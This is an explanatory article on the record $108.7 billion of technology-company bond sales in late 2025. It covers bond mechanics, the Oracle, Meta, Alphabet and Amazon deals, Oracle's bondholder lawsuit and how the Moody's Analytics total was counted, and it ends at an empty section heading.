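# The record $108.7 billion of technology bonds sold in the fourth quarter of 2025

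## How corporate bonds work and how technology companies financed themselves before 2025

In the last three months of 2025, technology companies sold $108.7 billion of corporate bonds, more than in any earlier quarter and about double the total for the quarter before. The Washington Post published the figure, which comes from the research and data firm Moody's Analytics, in a January 2026 article that also ran in The Inquirer as *Big Tech is taking on more debt than ever* (2026). Oracle, Alphabet, Meta and others were spending heavily on data centers, the warehouses of computer chips that train and run artificial intelligence, and had begun to borrow for it. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, warned in the article that paying for risky ventures with debt endangers the financial system and, through it, the wider economy. Whether he is right depends on who owns the bonds, how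 those owners could lose money, and how much of the $108.7 billion was additional debt.

### Moody's Analytics and Mark Zandi

Moody's Corporation runs two businesses that are easy to confuse. Moody's Ratings grades borrowers on how likely they are to repay. The other business, which includes Moody's Analytics, sells data, research and what the company calls "decision solutions" to banks, insurers, companies and public bodies, and issues no credit ratings. The company added to the confusion when it announced, in *A bold evolution of the Moody's brand*, that its rating agency would trade as Moody's Ratings and Moody's Analytics simply as "Moody's". The Post accordingly introduced Zandi as chief economist "for Moody's", and readers could easily have mistaken his remark for a rating agency's verdict on Oracle or Meta.

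A comment by Zandi does not have the formal effect of a downgrade by Moody's Ratings, which can raise a company's borrowing costs within the day and oblige some investors, under their own rules, to sell. The slides for *Economic Data Quality and Alternative Sources* (Zandi, DiNatale and colleagues, 2025) carry a notice that the views in them do not reflect those of Moody's Ratings. They also disclose that most borrowers pay the agency for their ratings.

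Zandi specializes in the economy as a whole. According to his Moody's Analytics biography, *Mark Zandi*, he cofounded the research firm Economy.com, which Moody's bought in 2005, and often testifies before Congress. One of his two books, *Financial Shock*, is about the collapse of subprime mortgages, the last time American debt brought down a large part of the financial system.

### How a company sells a bond

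A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. The company promises to pay interest, known as the coupon, and to repay the amount borrowed (the principal, or face value) on a fixed date, the maturity. Most bonds pay a fixed coupon, usually twice a year, though some pay a floating rate that follows the market. Bondholders own no part of the company. *What Are Corporate Bonds?*, a guide from the SEC, the US securities regulator, explains that they receive only their interest and principal however profitable the company becomes, but are paid before shareholders in a bankruptcy. If AI turns out to be very profitable, nearly all of the gain will therefore go to shareholders. Bond investors think mostly about what could go wrong, because the most they can receive is what the company promised at the start.

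Some bonds are secured by property or equipment that the holders can seize if the company defaults. Large technology companies mostly sell unsecured bonds, which are backed only by the company's general ability to pay. The bond contract may include covenants, which are terms that limit how much more the company can borrow or require it to keep certain financial ratios. The company must state how it plans to use the money in the prospectus, the document that offers the bonds for sale, but the wording can be too broad for anyone to trace the money to a particular data center. In its filing, for instance, Apple listed "general corporate purposes", which included both stock buybacks and capital spending.

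Investment banks handle the sale as underwriters. Krause's *The process of underwriting* describes the usual arrangement, in which several banks form a syndicate under a lead bank, sound out investors, set a price range, take bids and divide the bonds among the bidders. Big American companies keep a standing registration with the SEC, and so, according to the trade guide *Investment Grade Bond Syndication*, many deals launch and price in a single day. The banks open with "price talk", a first indication of the interest rate. They lower the rate if demand is strong and raise it if demand is weak. A borrower selling a large amount at once often has to offer a slightly higher yield than its existing bonds have in the market, and traders call the difference the new-issue concession.

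The buyers are for the most part institutions. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* put total holdings of corporate and foreign bonds at about $17.2 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, a total that also includes asset-backed securities. Investors outside the United States held 29% of it and American insurance companies 28%, most of that in life insurance. Mutual funds, exchange-traded funds and closed-end funds together had 24%, and pension funds 9%. US-chartered banks owned only about 4%. Losses on corporate bonds would therefore reach savers and policyholders well before they reached many bank balance sheets, at least by the direct route. (Banks also lend to some of the funds and companies involved, so the direct route is not the only one.)

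### Ratings, yields and how a holder loses money

Rating agencies grade bonds by the risk of default. Bonds rated BBB- or higher (Baa3 on Moody's scale) are investment grade. Bonds rated lower are called high-yield or junk, and have to pay more interest to attract buyers. The five companies at the center of the AI borrowing are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Analysts call them hyperscalers because they run cloud data centers on a very large scale. All five are investment grade. Quartz (2026) listed Microsoft at AAA, the top grade, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon in the AA range, and Oracle at BBB, two downgrades from junk.

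A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it to maturity. A corporate bond's yield consists of the yield on a US government bond of similar maturity plus a credit spread, the extra yield that investors demand for lending to a company instead. Spreads are quoted in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The average spread on American corporate bonds reached 86 basis points in November 2025, according to Simply Wall St's *AI Companies Hit The Bond Market* (2025), compared with 245 in 2001 and 640 in 2009.

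Price and yield move in opposite directions, and the arithmetic is worth following once. Take a new ten-year bond with a face value of $1,000 and a 5% coupon, paid once a year. It sells for $1,000 when similar bonds yield 5%. Suppose the market yield then rises to 6%. Nobody will pay $1,000 for $50 a year when the same money buys $60 a year elsewhere, so the price drops until the old bond also yields 6%:

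50/1.06 + 50/1.06² + … + 50/1.06¹⁰ + 1,000/1.06¹⁰ ≈ 368 + 558 = $926

The coupons are worth $368 today, and the repayment of principal is worth $558. An investor who has to sell loses about 7%, even though the company has not missed a payment. The SEC's *Fixed Income Investments* gives a similar example, in which a 3% bond with nine years left falls from $1,000 to $925 when market rates rise from 3% to 4%.

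The bond's price falls by the same amount whatever pushes its yield up. Government bond yields may have risen by a percentage point, or they may have stayed at 4% while investors became nervous about the borrower and its spread rose from 100 basis points to 200. In the second case, the holder has lost money on the company's credit without any default. An insurer that keeps the bond for ten years still receives every payment if the company stays solvent. A bond fund has to show the loss at once, and it may have to sell if its own investors withdraw their money.

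Longer bonds lose more of their value when yields rise. The same one-point rise lowers the price of a 30-year bond with a 5% coupon to about $862. Much of the debt the hyperscalers later sold had maturities of 30 years or more, as Baynes noted in *Economics and markets* (2026), a commentary for the fund manager Vanguard.

Investors can also insure against default, or bet on it, with a credit default swap (CDS). The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower defaults. The premium rises when investors see more risk, so analysts use it as a gauge of worry, though an imperfect one. In *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a body owned by central banks, attributed rising premiums on the hyperscalers partly to doubts about whether their projects would pay off and partly to the large quantity of bonds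 on sale.

### Four ways to count debt

"Tech companies borrowed $100 billion" can mean several things. Gross issuance is the face value of all the new bonds sold in a period. Non-refinancing issuance leaves out bonds sold to repay old debt. If a company sells $10 billion of bonds and uses $6 billion to pay off maturing ones, its gross issuance is $10 billion but its debt grows by only $4 billion. Quartz reported forecasts of $2.2 trillion in gross US corporate issuance for 2025, which imply a net figure, after repayments, of roughly $726 billion, or about a third.

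Debt outstanding is the total still owed at a given date. According to the Federal Reserve's accounts, nonfinancial corporations in the United States had $7.87 trillion of bonds outstanding at the end of September 2025 and $7.92 trillion at the end of December. That increase of about $48 billion is less than half of the $108.7 billion that technology companies alone sold in those three months. The two series cover slightly different borrowers, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading, but the comparison is a reason not to read gross sales as growth in the country's debt.

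The stock of outstanding debt also helps in judging the size of new bond sales. The investment firm Payden & Rygel, in *IG issuance as a share of US nonfinancial corporate debt* (2026), noted that the debt market grows with the economy, so record dollar sales are to be expected in many years. It put the $1.8 trillion of investment-grade bonds that analysts expected for 2026 at about 12% of corporate debt. That is a good reason not to be alarmed by the market's total, but it is less reassuring about the handful of borrowers whose share of that total is rising fast.

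Inflation complicates comparisons across years. If prices rise by 20% between two dates, $100 billion of bonds sold on the first is equivalent to $120 billion sold on the second. After adjustment for inflation, technology companies borrowed more in 2021 than in 2025.

### Cash, capital spending and borrowing out of sight

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. A company with $100 billion of operating cash and $40 billion of capital expenditure has $60 billion left for dividends, buybacks, acquisitions or savings. If its capital expenditure rises to $110 billion, it is $10 billion short before it has paid its shareholders anything, and it must draw on its savings, issue shares or borrow.

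Issuing shares dilutes the existing owners. Debt has another attraction, which Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) set out in *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin: it spreads the cost over years and can match the long life of a data center. (The match is looser for the chips inside, which age much faster than the building.)

Instead of selling bonds, a technology company can finance a data center less visibly by helping to set up a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate legal entity that builds or buys the data center and borrows against it. In the common form that the BIS describes, outside investors put in most of the equity, and the technology company keeps a minority stake and signs a long lease. The SPV uses the rent to pay its lenders. Most of the debt stays off the technology company's balance sheet, but the company must still pay the rent and may have guaranteed part of the debt.

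The lenders are often private credit funds, which negotiate loans directly with borrowers and hold them until they mature. These funds managed more than $2.2 trillion by early 2026, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, who estimated their outstanding loans to AI-related companies at over $200 billion. Such loans are expensive, with an average spread of 6.2 percentage points, about seven times that of corporate bonds in late 2025. However, many of the borrowers are far weaker companies than Microsoft or Alphabet.

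### Technology companies as reluctant borrowers

For most of the decade before 2025, the hyperscalers had little need to borrow. Their capital expenditure averaged 40% of operating cash flow over ten years, according to a UBS estimate reported by Quartz. Aldasoro and colleagues found that they carried substantially less debt for their size than other American companies. In 2024, operating cash still covered most of their combined capital spending, according to *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, a Chicago Booth article by the finance scholar Stefan Hepp. Earlier build-outs, including telecommunications in the 1990s, relied much more on borrowing.

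The five companies sold an average of $28 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Bank of America analysts cited by Tracy (2026) for Reuters. Baynes, using Bloomberg data, put the average at roughly $35 billion. Both describe their figures as US bond issuance, and neither explains the difference. Either amount was small compared with the companies' cash from operations, which totaled $378 billion in 2023 alone. Technology and communications companies together usually accounted for only about a tenth of US corporate bond sales, according to Simply Wall St, while making up 45% of the value of the S&P 500.

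Technology companies with large cash holdings still borrowed in 2020 and 2021, largely because interest rates were so low. The Federal Reserve had cut its policy rate almost to zero in the pandemic, and yields on corporate bonds fell too. Since a fixed coupon lasts for the life of the bond, a company could lock in the low rate for ten years or longer. On $10 billion of ten-year bonds, a 2% coupon costs $200 million a year. A 5% coupon, around what the strongest technology companies paid in 2025, costs $500 million a year, or $3 billion more over the decade. At the lower rates, it made sense to borrow even without a project to fund, whether to replace older bonds with higher coupons, buy back shares or hold more cash.

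Investors who bought low-rate bonds did less well than the companies that issued them. If market yields rise from 2% to 5%, the price of a ten-year bond with a 2% coupon falls from $1,000 to about $768. The companies pay more later, when those bonds mature and they have to refinance at higher rates. Simply Wall St expected a good deal of pandemic-era corporate debt to need refinancing in 2026 and 2027. Refinancing increases gross issuance without adding to what companies owe.

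After interest rates rose, the hyperscalers sold few bonds. Their share of new investment-grade bonds in the United States fell from about 6% in 2022 to around 2% in 2023 and 2024, according to Vanguard. Alphabet sold no bonds between 2020 and April 2025, when it raised $12.5 billion in dollars and euros, the credit news service 9fin reported.

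## The bond sales of 2025 that led to the record

Alphabet returned to the bond market in April, early in a strong year for technology bonds. By September 25, technology companies had raised about $157 billion in the US public market, roughly 70% more than in the same period of 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Big Tech's Costly AI Bet Rides on Hundreds of Billions of Debt* (2025). Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips, sold $10 billion in March. The chipmaker Broadcom sold about $14 billion in January, July and September, according to S&P Global's *Oracle, Broadcom offerings drive YOY surge in IT capital market activity* (2026). Oracle raised the most, nearly $26 billion in two sales.

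Investors were charging companies very little for credit risk. In mid-September, the average spread on investment-grade bonds fell to its lowest in almost three decades (Treasury & Risk, *US Corporate Bond Sales Surge as Borrowing Costs Keep Falling*, 2025). Mark Clegg, a bond trader at Allspring Global Investments, said that new-issue concessions had disappeared, even on very large sales. Companies of all kinds sold more than $190 billion of investment-grade bonds that month.

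### Oracle's $18 billion sale

Oracle had spent years well behind Amazon, Microsoft and Google in renting out computing power. In September 2025 it disclosed a five-year, $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its share price jumped 36%. Supply begins in 2027 and covers roughly 4.5 gigawatts of data-center capacity, according to Rosen Law Firm's *Complaint for Violations of the Securities Act of 1933* (2026), a later lawsuit over Oracle's bonds. The contract averages $60 billion a year, compared with the $67 billion of revenue Oracle expected from all its customers in the year to May 2026.

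Oracle had to pay for data centers before it could rent them out and collect OpenAI's payments. Its cash flow had turned negative in 2025 for the first time since 1992, and analysts did not expect it to recover until 2029. On September 24, two weeks after the OpenAI announcement, Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in six parts, maturing in five to 40 years. Treasury & Risk's *Oracle Raises $18 Billion in Second-Biggest Bond Sale This Year* (2025) put peak demand at nearly $88 billion, almost five times the amount offered. That demand allowed the banks to cut the spread on the 40-year bond from about 165 basis points in the first price talk to 137.

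Robert Schiffman, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought the lenders' confidence was reasonable because Oracle was building for customers who had already signed contracts. The research firm CreditSights estimated that Oracle would need to issue around $65 billion of debt through 2028. On the day of the sale, the price of insuring Oracle's debt against default rose to its highest since early May.

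Oracle's sale fell six days before the end of the third quarter, so it is not part of the $108.7 billion. Oracle's *Annual Report 10-K* (2026) lists no bonds issued between October and December. Oracle, the technology company whose debt worried investors most that winter, therefore seems to have added nothing to the record quarter. Its sale would have made up about a third of the previous quarter's Moody's Analytics total of roughly $54 billion.

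### Meta, Alphabet and Amazon

On October 29, Meta reported that its third-quarter profit had fallen 83% to $2.7 billion, mainly because of a one-time, non-cash tax charge of $15.93 billion (Meta, 2025). It expected to pay less tax in the following years. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, warned that the company would spend even more aggressively on AI in 2026. The next day Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in six parts, the largest corporate bond sale of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $30 Billion of Bonds as AI Frenzy Fuels Record Orders* (2025).

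Investors ordered about $125 billion of the bonds. The previous record was $120 billion, for a $40 billion sale by the pharmacy company CVS Health in 2018, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's Jumbo Bond Sale Draws Record $125 Billion of Orders* (2025). Meta told investors that it would use the money to "term out" its spending on AI and data centers, meaning fund it with long-term debt, according to The DESK's *Origination*. Meta ranked first among large technology companies in its use of debt for data centers in 2025, according to Moody's data reported by The Inquirer.

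Alphabet followed on November 3 with bond sales in dollars and euros. Its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025) lists eight dollar bonds totaling $17.5 billion and six euro bonds totaling €6.5 billion. Half of the dollar debt matures in 2045 or later, including $2.75 billion due in 2075. The three-year euro bond has a coupon of 2.375%, compared with 3.875% on the three-year fixed-rate dollar bond. Alphabet has to repay the euro bond in euros, so the lower rate may not save it money if the euro rises against the dollar. The euro bond was priced at 25 basis points over mid-swaps, the usual reference rate for euro debt, according to The Star's *Alphabet sells US$25bil bonds* (2025).

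Alphabet raised the money for general corporate purposes, which could include refinancing old debt. 9fin also expected the bonds to fund part of Alphabet's $32 billion purchase of the cybersecurity company Wiz. Counting the whole sale as "AI debt" would therefore probably overstate how much Alphabet borrowed for data centers.

Amazon sold $15 billion of bonds on November 17, its first in dollars since 2022. Amazon's *Final Term Sheet* (2025) lists six bonds maturing from 2028 to 2065, with spreads from 30 basis points on the shortest to 85 on the longest. Orders reached $80 billion, according to Investing.com's *Amazon announces $15 bln US bond offering amid AI spending spree* (2025). Investors paid $14.961 billion for the bonds and Amazon expected to keep $14.926 billion (Amazon, 2025), so the underwriters' discount and other costs came to about $35 million, or less than 0.25%.

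TechInformed reported that Amazon's prospectus allowed for capital expenditure, acquisitions, debt repayment and share buybacks, among other uses. A spokesperson later told the Post that the money was going to business investments, capital expenditure and repaying earlier debt, without saying how much went to each.

The coupons give a rough idea of how lenders ranked the borrowers:

| Year due | Oracle (September) | Alphabet (November) | Amazon (November) |
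|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.450% | 4.100% | 4.100% |
| 2035 | 5.200% | 4.700% | 4.650% |
| 2055 | 5.950% | 5.450% | 5.450% |
| Longest bond | 6.100% (2065) | 5.700% (2075) | 5.550% (2065) |

Oracle paid about half a percentage point more interest than Alphabet or Amazon on ten-year and 30-year bonds. On $10 billion of 30-year bonds, that difference costs $50 million a year, or $1.5 billion over their life. Government yields also moved between September and November, so spreads over those yields are a better comparison. Oracle's spread was also higher, at 137 basis points on its 40-year bond compared with 85 on Amazon's.

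### The other $46.2 billion

The dollar bonds that Meta, Alphabet and Amazon sold add up to $62.5 billion, or 57% of the $108.7 billion. The Post did not print the list of sales behind the Moody's Analytics total, but it almost certainly includes all three companies' sales, given their size and dates. The make-up of the remaining $46.2 billion is much less certain.

Alphabet's euro bonds, worth roughly $7.5 billion, would fill part of the gap if Moody's Analytics counts bonds in foreign currencies. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, sold $2.59 billion of convertible notes in December. Some counts leave out convertible notes, which holders can exchange for shares. Other companies likely to be in the total appear in charts that the Japanese bank MUFG compiled that month. It listed 2025 bond sales of $9 billion by the computer maker Dell, $8 billion by Amphenol, which makes connectors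 and cables, and $5 billion each by Cisco and IBM. Those totals cover the whole year, so some of the sales may have come before October. MUFG's list also includes American Express, at $14 billion, and Visa, at $4 billion, which many people would not call technology companies.

Judging by S&P Global's monthly figures, most of the missing bonds must date from October or come from companies that it doesn't class as information technology. North American companies in that sector raised only $5.62 billion in November, so the sector evidently excludes Amazon. They raised $10 billion in December, but $7 billion of that came from shares that Intel and Synopsys sold to Nvidia. That leaves at most about $8.6 billion of debt for the two months together. S&P Global's data have gaps, though. It recorded $14.5 billion for Oracle's September sale, which is too low by $3.5 billion, exactly the size of one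 of the six bonds in the sale.

### Meta's Louisiana data center

One financing would fill more than half of the gap if Moody's Analytics counted it. In mid-October, the investment firm Blue Owl Capital arranged $27 billion of debt for a joint venture that is building a very large data center for Meta in rural Louisiana. The borrower is the venture rather than Meta.

If Meta had raised the $27 billion by selling more of its own bonds, its bond sales in October would have totaled $57 billion instead of $30 billion, and all of it would have appeared as debt on its balance sheet. Ren (2025), in *An AI Bubble?*, a Bloomberg Opinion column, called the joint-venture structure creative accounting. Lenders to a joint venture, unlike holders of Meta's own bonds, have no general claim on the company and depend on the terms of its lease and guarantees. But Meta needs the data center and has to pay for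 it either way.

A tally of technology bonds can easily leave out such a deal because the borrower is a new entity with an unfamiliar name. 9fin also classed the debt as a private credit loan, which would exclude it from a count of bonds. In early November, 9fin calculated that technology companies had sold $85 billion of investment-grade bonds publicly in two months and had raised, or were about to raise, another $65 billion privately. A count of only the public bonds would therefore have left out more than two-fifths of the borrowing. The private amount consisted of Meta's $27 billion and a $38 billion loan package for data centers that Oracle would use.

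Besides keeping debt off their books, borrowing privately gave companies more flexible early repayment and let them keep more of their business details confidential. MUFG reproduced a forecast that private credit would provide $800 billion for data centers worldwide from 2025 to 2028, and corporate debt only $200 billion. The corporate debt figure soon looked low. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had taken on $121 billion of debt in 2025 alone by November 20, according to Goldman Sachs analysts cited in *More Big Tech company debt ‘would increase the macro risks’* (Edwards, 2025), though not all of it was for data centers.

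### Why profitable companies borrowed

The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky asked in the Post, "If these companies are so profitable, why are they using debt?" He saw the borrowing as a sign of how enormous the spending had become. By then, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had told investors to expect about $380 billion of capital expenditure in 2025.

Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft could still pay for their capital spending out of operating cash, judging by MUFG's figures. MUFG put their capital expenditure over twelve months at $342 billion and their free cash flow at $306 billion. If it used free cash flow in its usual sense, with capital expenditure already subtracted, the five companies took in about $648 billion from operations and had $306 billion left after buying buildings and equipment. On that basis, capital spending took 53% of their operating cash, well above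 the ten-year average of 40% that UBS had estimated for the hyperscalers. Much commentary, like MUFG's chart, said that capital spending had overtaken free cash flow, but that comparison is misleading because it subtracts the spending twice.

The shortfall appears once dividends and share buybacks are included, as MUFG noted in its text. As a group, these companies could have paid for their data centers out of income if they had returned less cash to shareholders. They borrowed to fund both. Oracle had much less choice because its operations no longer covered its capital spending, even before dividends.

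Lenders also charged the strongest borrowers little for credit risk, although overall interest rates were higher than during the pandemic in 2021. Amazon's $2 billion of 40-year bonds cost it $111 million a year in interest, only about $17 million more than the US government would have paid. A company that expects to need a great deal of money for years has reason to borrow while investors are eager. Richard Wolff, who runs US bond syndication for the French bank Société Générale, told 9fin that the hyperscalers seemed to be doing that: "they want to build up the coffers."

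Mark Mahaney, who covers technology companies at the investment bank Evercore ISI, put more weight on the share price, which selling new shares would probably have pushed down. He sees a large bond sale as a sign that managers are "confident or cocky" about the future, because they have promised steady payments that only steady cash flow can cover.

The balance sheets, except Oracle's, mostly support Mahaney's view. Goldman analysts estimated that the large hyperscalers other than Oracle could in theory add $700 billion of debt. According to CreditSights figures cited by MUFG, the hyperscalers' liabilities fell from 59% of their assets in late 2022 to 48% by the third quarter of 2025. The average for S&P 500 companies was a little under 80%. One portfolio manager told 9fin that Meta had just doubled its debt and that "its leverage barely went up."

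Kedrosky doubted that the data centers would earn back their cost, which a balance sheet cannot settle. He described AI as the first bubble to combine real estate, technology and government policy. Bain & Company had estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion of additional annual revenue by 2030 to justify the investment, and Morningstar put AI revenue at the time at about $20 billion a year. If revenue fell far short, Meta or Alphabet could still repay their bonds from advertising income, though their shareholders would bear most of the loss. Companies without such a business would be in much more trouble, and the portfolio manager who was relaxed about Meta gave the same warning about smaller AI-related firms.

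By late November the volume of sales was starting to affect prices. Guy LeBas, chief fixed income strategist at Janney Capital Management, told Edwards that the average investment-grade spread had risen from about 70 basis points to 85, and attributed the rise to the extra supply. According to MUFG, spreads on technology bonds rose from 57 basis points on September 19 to 78 in mid-December. Morgan Stanley expected technology companies to borrow as much as $1.5 trillion by 2028 and argued that this could widen spreads across the whole market, according to Bloomberg's *Big Tech’s AI Debt Wave Threatening to Swamp Credit Markets* (2025). An extra 21 basis points adds $21 million a year to the cost of $10 billion of new bonds, too little to change Alphabet's or Amazon's plans.

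### Oracle's default swaps and the bondholder lawsuit

Oracle's lenders became nervous much faster than those of the other hyperscalers. Within weeks of the September sale, reports emerged that banks were preparing $38 billion of loans for two data centers, in Texas and Wisconsin, that would serve the OpenAI contract. PitchBook's *Meta completes $30B bond deal amid AI investment surge* noted that Oracle's September bonds had traded poorly despite the $88 billion of orders. On December 10, Oracle raised its capital expenditure forecast for the fiscal year by about $15 billion. It had burned through $10 billion of cash, and the next day it disclosed $248 billion of lease commitments running for 15 to 19 years, according to *Oracle Corporation*, a summary by Kessler Topaz, a law firm that is suing the company.

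The price of a five-year credit default swap on Oracle more than tripled between September and mid-December, to 156 basis points. MUFG put the price for an index of investment-grade companies at 52. Insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt cost about $156,000 a year, up from roughly $45,000. Traders often estimate the annual probability of default by dividing the premium by the share of the debt that lenders would expect to lose in a default, conventionally 60%. For Oracle this gives 2.6% a year, or about 12% over five years. The true odds were probably lower, because the premium includes compensation for bearing the risk and rises when many lenders want to hedge at once. MUFG attributed the increase to the size of Oracle's debt-funded spending and the company's dependence on one customer, OpenAI, but described the core business as very strong.

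On January 14, 2026, the Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan, which had bought some of the September bonds, sued Oracle, its top executives and the banks that underwrote the sale. The case is in the Supreme Court of the State of New York, a trial court, according to Scott+Scott's *Securities Class Action Against Oracle, Major US Banks* (2026), a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers. Bloomberg's *Oracle Is Sued Over Disclosures Tied to 2025 Bond Offering* (2026) reported that the pension plan claims Oracle did not tell investors it needed a "significant amount of additional debt" for its AI data centers.

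Rosen Law Firm's complaint over the same bonds, with the plaintiff's name left blank, relies on the Securities Act of 1933. Under that law, investors can recover losses if the offering documents left out important facts, even if they can't prove that the company meant to deceive them. Oracle had warned in its prospectus that it "may incur additional indebtedness." The complaint argues that "may" was misleading because Oracle was already arranging the debt when it sold the bonds.

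Bondholders told the court that the later loans had blindsided them, according to Insurance Journal (2026). That is hard to accept in full, because the OpenAI contract was public, Oracle's cash flow was negative, and CreditSights had estimated at the time of the sale that the company would need to issue tens of billions of dollars more. The claim is stronger on timing, since an investor who expected Oracle to borrow heavily over three years could still have wanted to know about $38 billion in loans coming within weeks, if Oracle was already planning them.

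Investors who had to sell lost money. When Oracle next issued 30-year bonds, in February 2026, it had to offer a coupon of 6.70%, up from 5.95% in September 2025. At a yield of 6.70%, a September bond with a face value of $1,000 is worth about $904, although some of that drop could reflect a rise in government yields rather than Oracle's credit.

Oracle's shareholders have brought a separate case in federal court in Delaware over what the company told them about its spending and revenue. Oracle says in its annual report that it has "meritorious defenses." The two sides are due to finish their written arguments on whether the case should be dismissed on December 18, 2026.

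The bondholders' case has gone further. On December 2, 2026, the New York judge refused Oracle's request to dismiss it, according to *甲骨文误导债持人隐瞒OpenAI依赖 法官拒驳回* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. The judge found it plausible that Oracle had misled investors about its overall creditworthiness and the value of the bonds. At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim, so the pension plan still has to prove them.

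## What the $108.7 billion figure counts

On January 23, 2026, Aaron Gregg reported in the Washington Post that technology companies sold a record $108.7 billion of bonds in the fourth quarter of 2025, roughly double the third-quarter total, and another $15.5 billion in the first two weeks of 2026. Gregg took the data from Moody's Analytics. In the same article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, he reported that technology companies issued $296.6 billion of bonds in 2021, measured in 2025 dollars, which was more than they issued in 2025.

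The article does not define a technology company or specify whether the total includes bonds in foreign currencies, bonds from foreign companies or bonds that replaced old debt. Moody's Analytics does not appear to have published this information elsewhere, but other figures provide at least rough answers to some of these questions.

### Which companies, currencies and purposes

The closest thing to a public definition is a chart in Moody's Analytics' *Macroeconomic Consequences of AI* (2026), the slides for a February webinar. It shows yearly bond sales since 2016 by AMD, Broadcom, Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon, Tesla, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. The slide gives no method. Its labels are also imprecise, since the heading describes the ten as "AI companies", the chart's title describes them as the "top-10 technology companies", and Tesla mostly sells cars.

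The $108.7 billion covers more companies than these ten, but it must include the best-known among them. Stock indexes classify Alphabet and Meta as communication services companies and Amazon as a retailer. Bloomberg data in an article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025) also place Meta in communications. A count that followed these labels would leave out the quarter's three largest known sellers and fall far short of $108.7 billion. S&P Global, which uses a narrow definition, found that fundraising by North American information technology companies peaked in September at $46.9 billion. October must have been lower, and November and December together had at most about $8.6 billion of debt, so the whole quarter comes to less than $56 billion on that definition.

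Telephone companies are harder to classify. In its list of the ten largest investment-grade bond sales of 2025, MUFG labels an $11 billion sale in November as telecom. If Moody's Analytics groups telecoms with technology, that sale would account for nearly a quarter of the $46.2 billion that remains after subtracting the Meta, Alphabet and Amazon dollar bonds. MUFG is inconsistent about which sales count as technology, giving six of the ten in its text but labeling only five in its list.

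There is a clue about currencies in a forecast that Zandi made in early December. He expected the ten largest AI companies to issue more than $120 billion in 2025, as Paoli (2025), in *Borrowing by AI companies represents a ‘mounting potential threat to the financial system’*, reported for Fortune. He presumably meant the ten in the chart. Five of them had already sold about $123 billion:

Meta 30 + Oracle 25.75 + Alphabet 37.5 + Amazon 15 + Broadcom 14.75 = 123

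Alphabet's share includes euro bonds from both April and November. Without the November bonds, worth about $7.5 billion, the five companies' total falls short of $120 billion. The other five might have made up the difference, but the simpler explanation is that Moody's Analytics counted the euro bonds. If it treats the whole sector the same way, Alphabet's November euro bonds are part of the record quarter's total too, and the unexplained part shrinks to $38.7 billion.

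Whether the figure includes refinancing matters most for Zandi's warning. On December 7, Zandi posted an analysis of "non-refinancing bond issuance by technology companies", according to *Moody’s senior economist flags AI companies ‘mounting threat’ to the economy*, a Finbold news report. If the Post's figure comes from the same series, the record is for new borrowing, which makes it more significant. But the Post wrote only that companies "issued" the bonds, which normally means gross sales, including refinancing.

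Tiger Brokers' *AI hyperscalers will drive higher US corporate bond supply in 2026* cites Barclays estimates that only about a third of what American companies issued in 2025 added to their debt. At that ratio, the $108.7 billion would include about $36 billion of additional debt. That figure is almost certainly too low, because Meta's $30 billion sale in October roughly doubled its debt, so very little of that sale can have replaced old bonds.

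Even a series meant to exclude refinancing has to rely on what companies disclose. Amazon listed debt repayment as one of several uses for the $15 billion it raised, but did not say how much would go to each. Anyone dividing that sale between new debt and refinancing has to make an assumption, and a data firm could reasonably count all of it as new.

### 2025 compared with 2021

The Post gave no total for 2025. A month later, in *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*, Ma (2026) wrote in Fortune that the record quarter had brought the full-year total to "nearly $300 billion". That looks very much like the Post's $296.6 billion assigned to the wrong year. Both figures could be right if the 2025 total was slightly below $296.6 billion, but the other evidence suggests it was a good deal lower.

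The arithmetic starts from the Post's statement that the fourth quarter was roughly double the third:

Third quarter: 108.7 ÷ 2 ≈ $54 billion
Second half: 108.7 + 54 ≈ $163 billion
First half: less than 296.6 − 163 ≈ $134 billion

If "roughly double" means between 1.8 and 2.2 times, bond sales in the second half totaled between $158 billion and $169 billion.

Ma's figure is right only if technology companies sold close to $190 billion of bonds in the first nine months. Bloomberg had counted $157 billion in the US public market by September 25, after Oracle's large sale. Adding the fourth quarter's $108.7 billion gives about $266 billion for the year. A second estimate starts from S&P Global's $162 billion of debt for North American information technology companies. Adding the bonds of Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, and the $3.5 billion that S&P Global missed at Oracle, brings it to about $248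 billion. Both estimates are rough because they combine sources that define the sector differently.

Zandi found in a December post that technology companies' borrowing in 2025 was running at a record in nominal dollars but was only near its past peaks after inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 19% between 2021 and 2025, so the Post's $296.6 billion was roughly $250 billion in 2021 dollars. If Zandi and the Post were using the same series, the 2025 total must lie between those two numbers. The first half would then be between $87 billion and $134 billion, and the fourth quarter would account for 37% to 43% of the year.

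So 2025 as a whole was not a record after inflation, and the fourth quarter may not have been either. The Post did not mention adjusting its quarterly comparison for inflation. In 2025 dollars, the average quarter of 2021 came to about $74 billion. One quarter of that year would have matched $108.7 billion if it had accounted for 37% of the annual total, with the other three averaging $63 billion. That is plausible, because bond sales in 2025 were at least that uneven. A strong quarter in 2020 could also have matched the figure, since prices have risen even more since then.

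Paoli reported Zandi's finding that large technology companies were issuing more bonds than they did in the late 1990s, even after adjusting for inflation. The record stands out less when compared with 2021, but that is less reassuring than it looks because borrowing cost much less that year.

### Why other totals for 2025 differ so much

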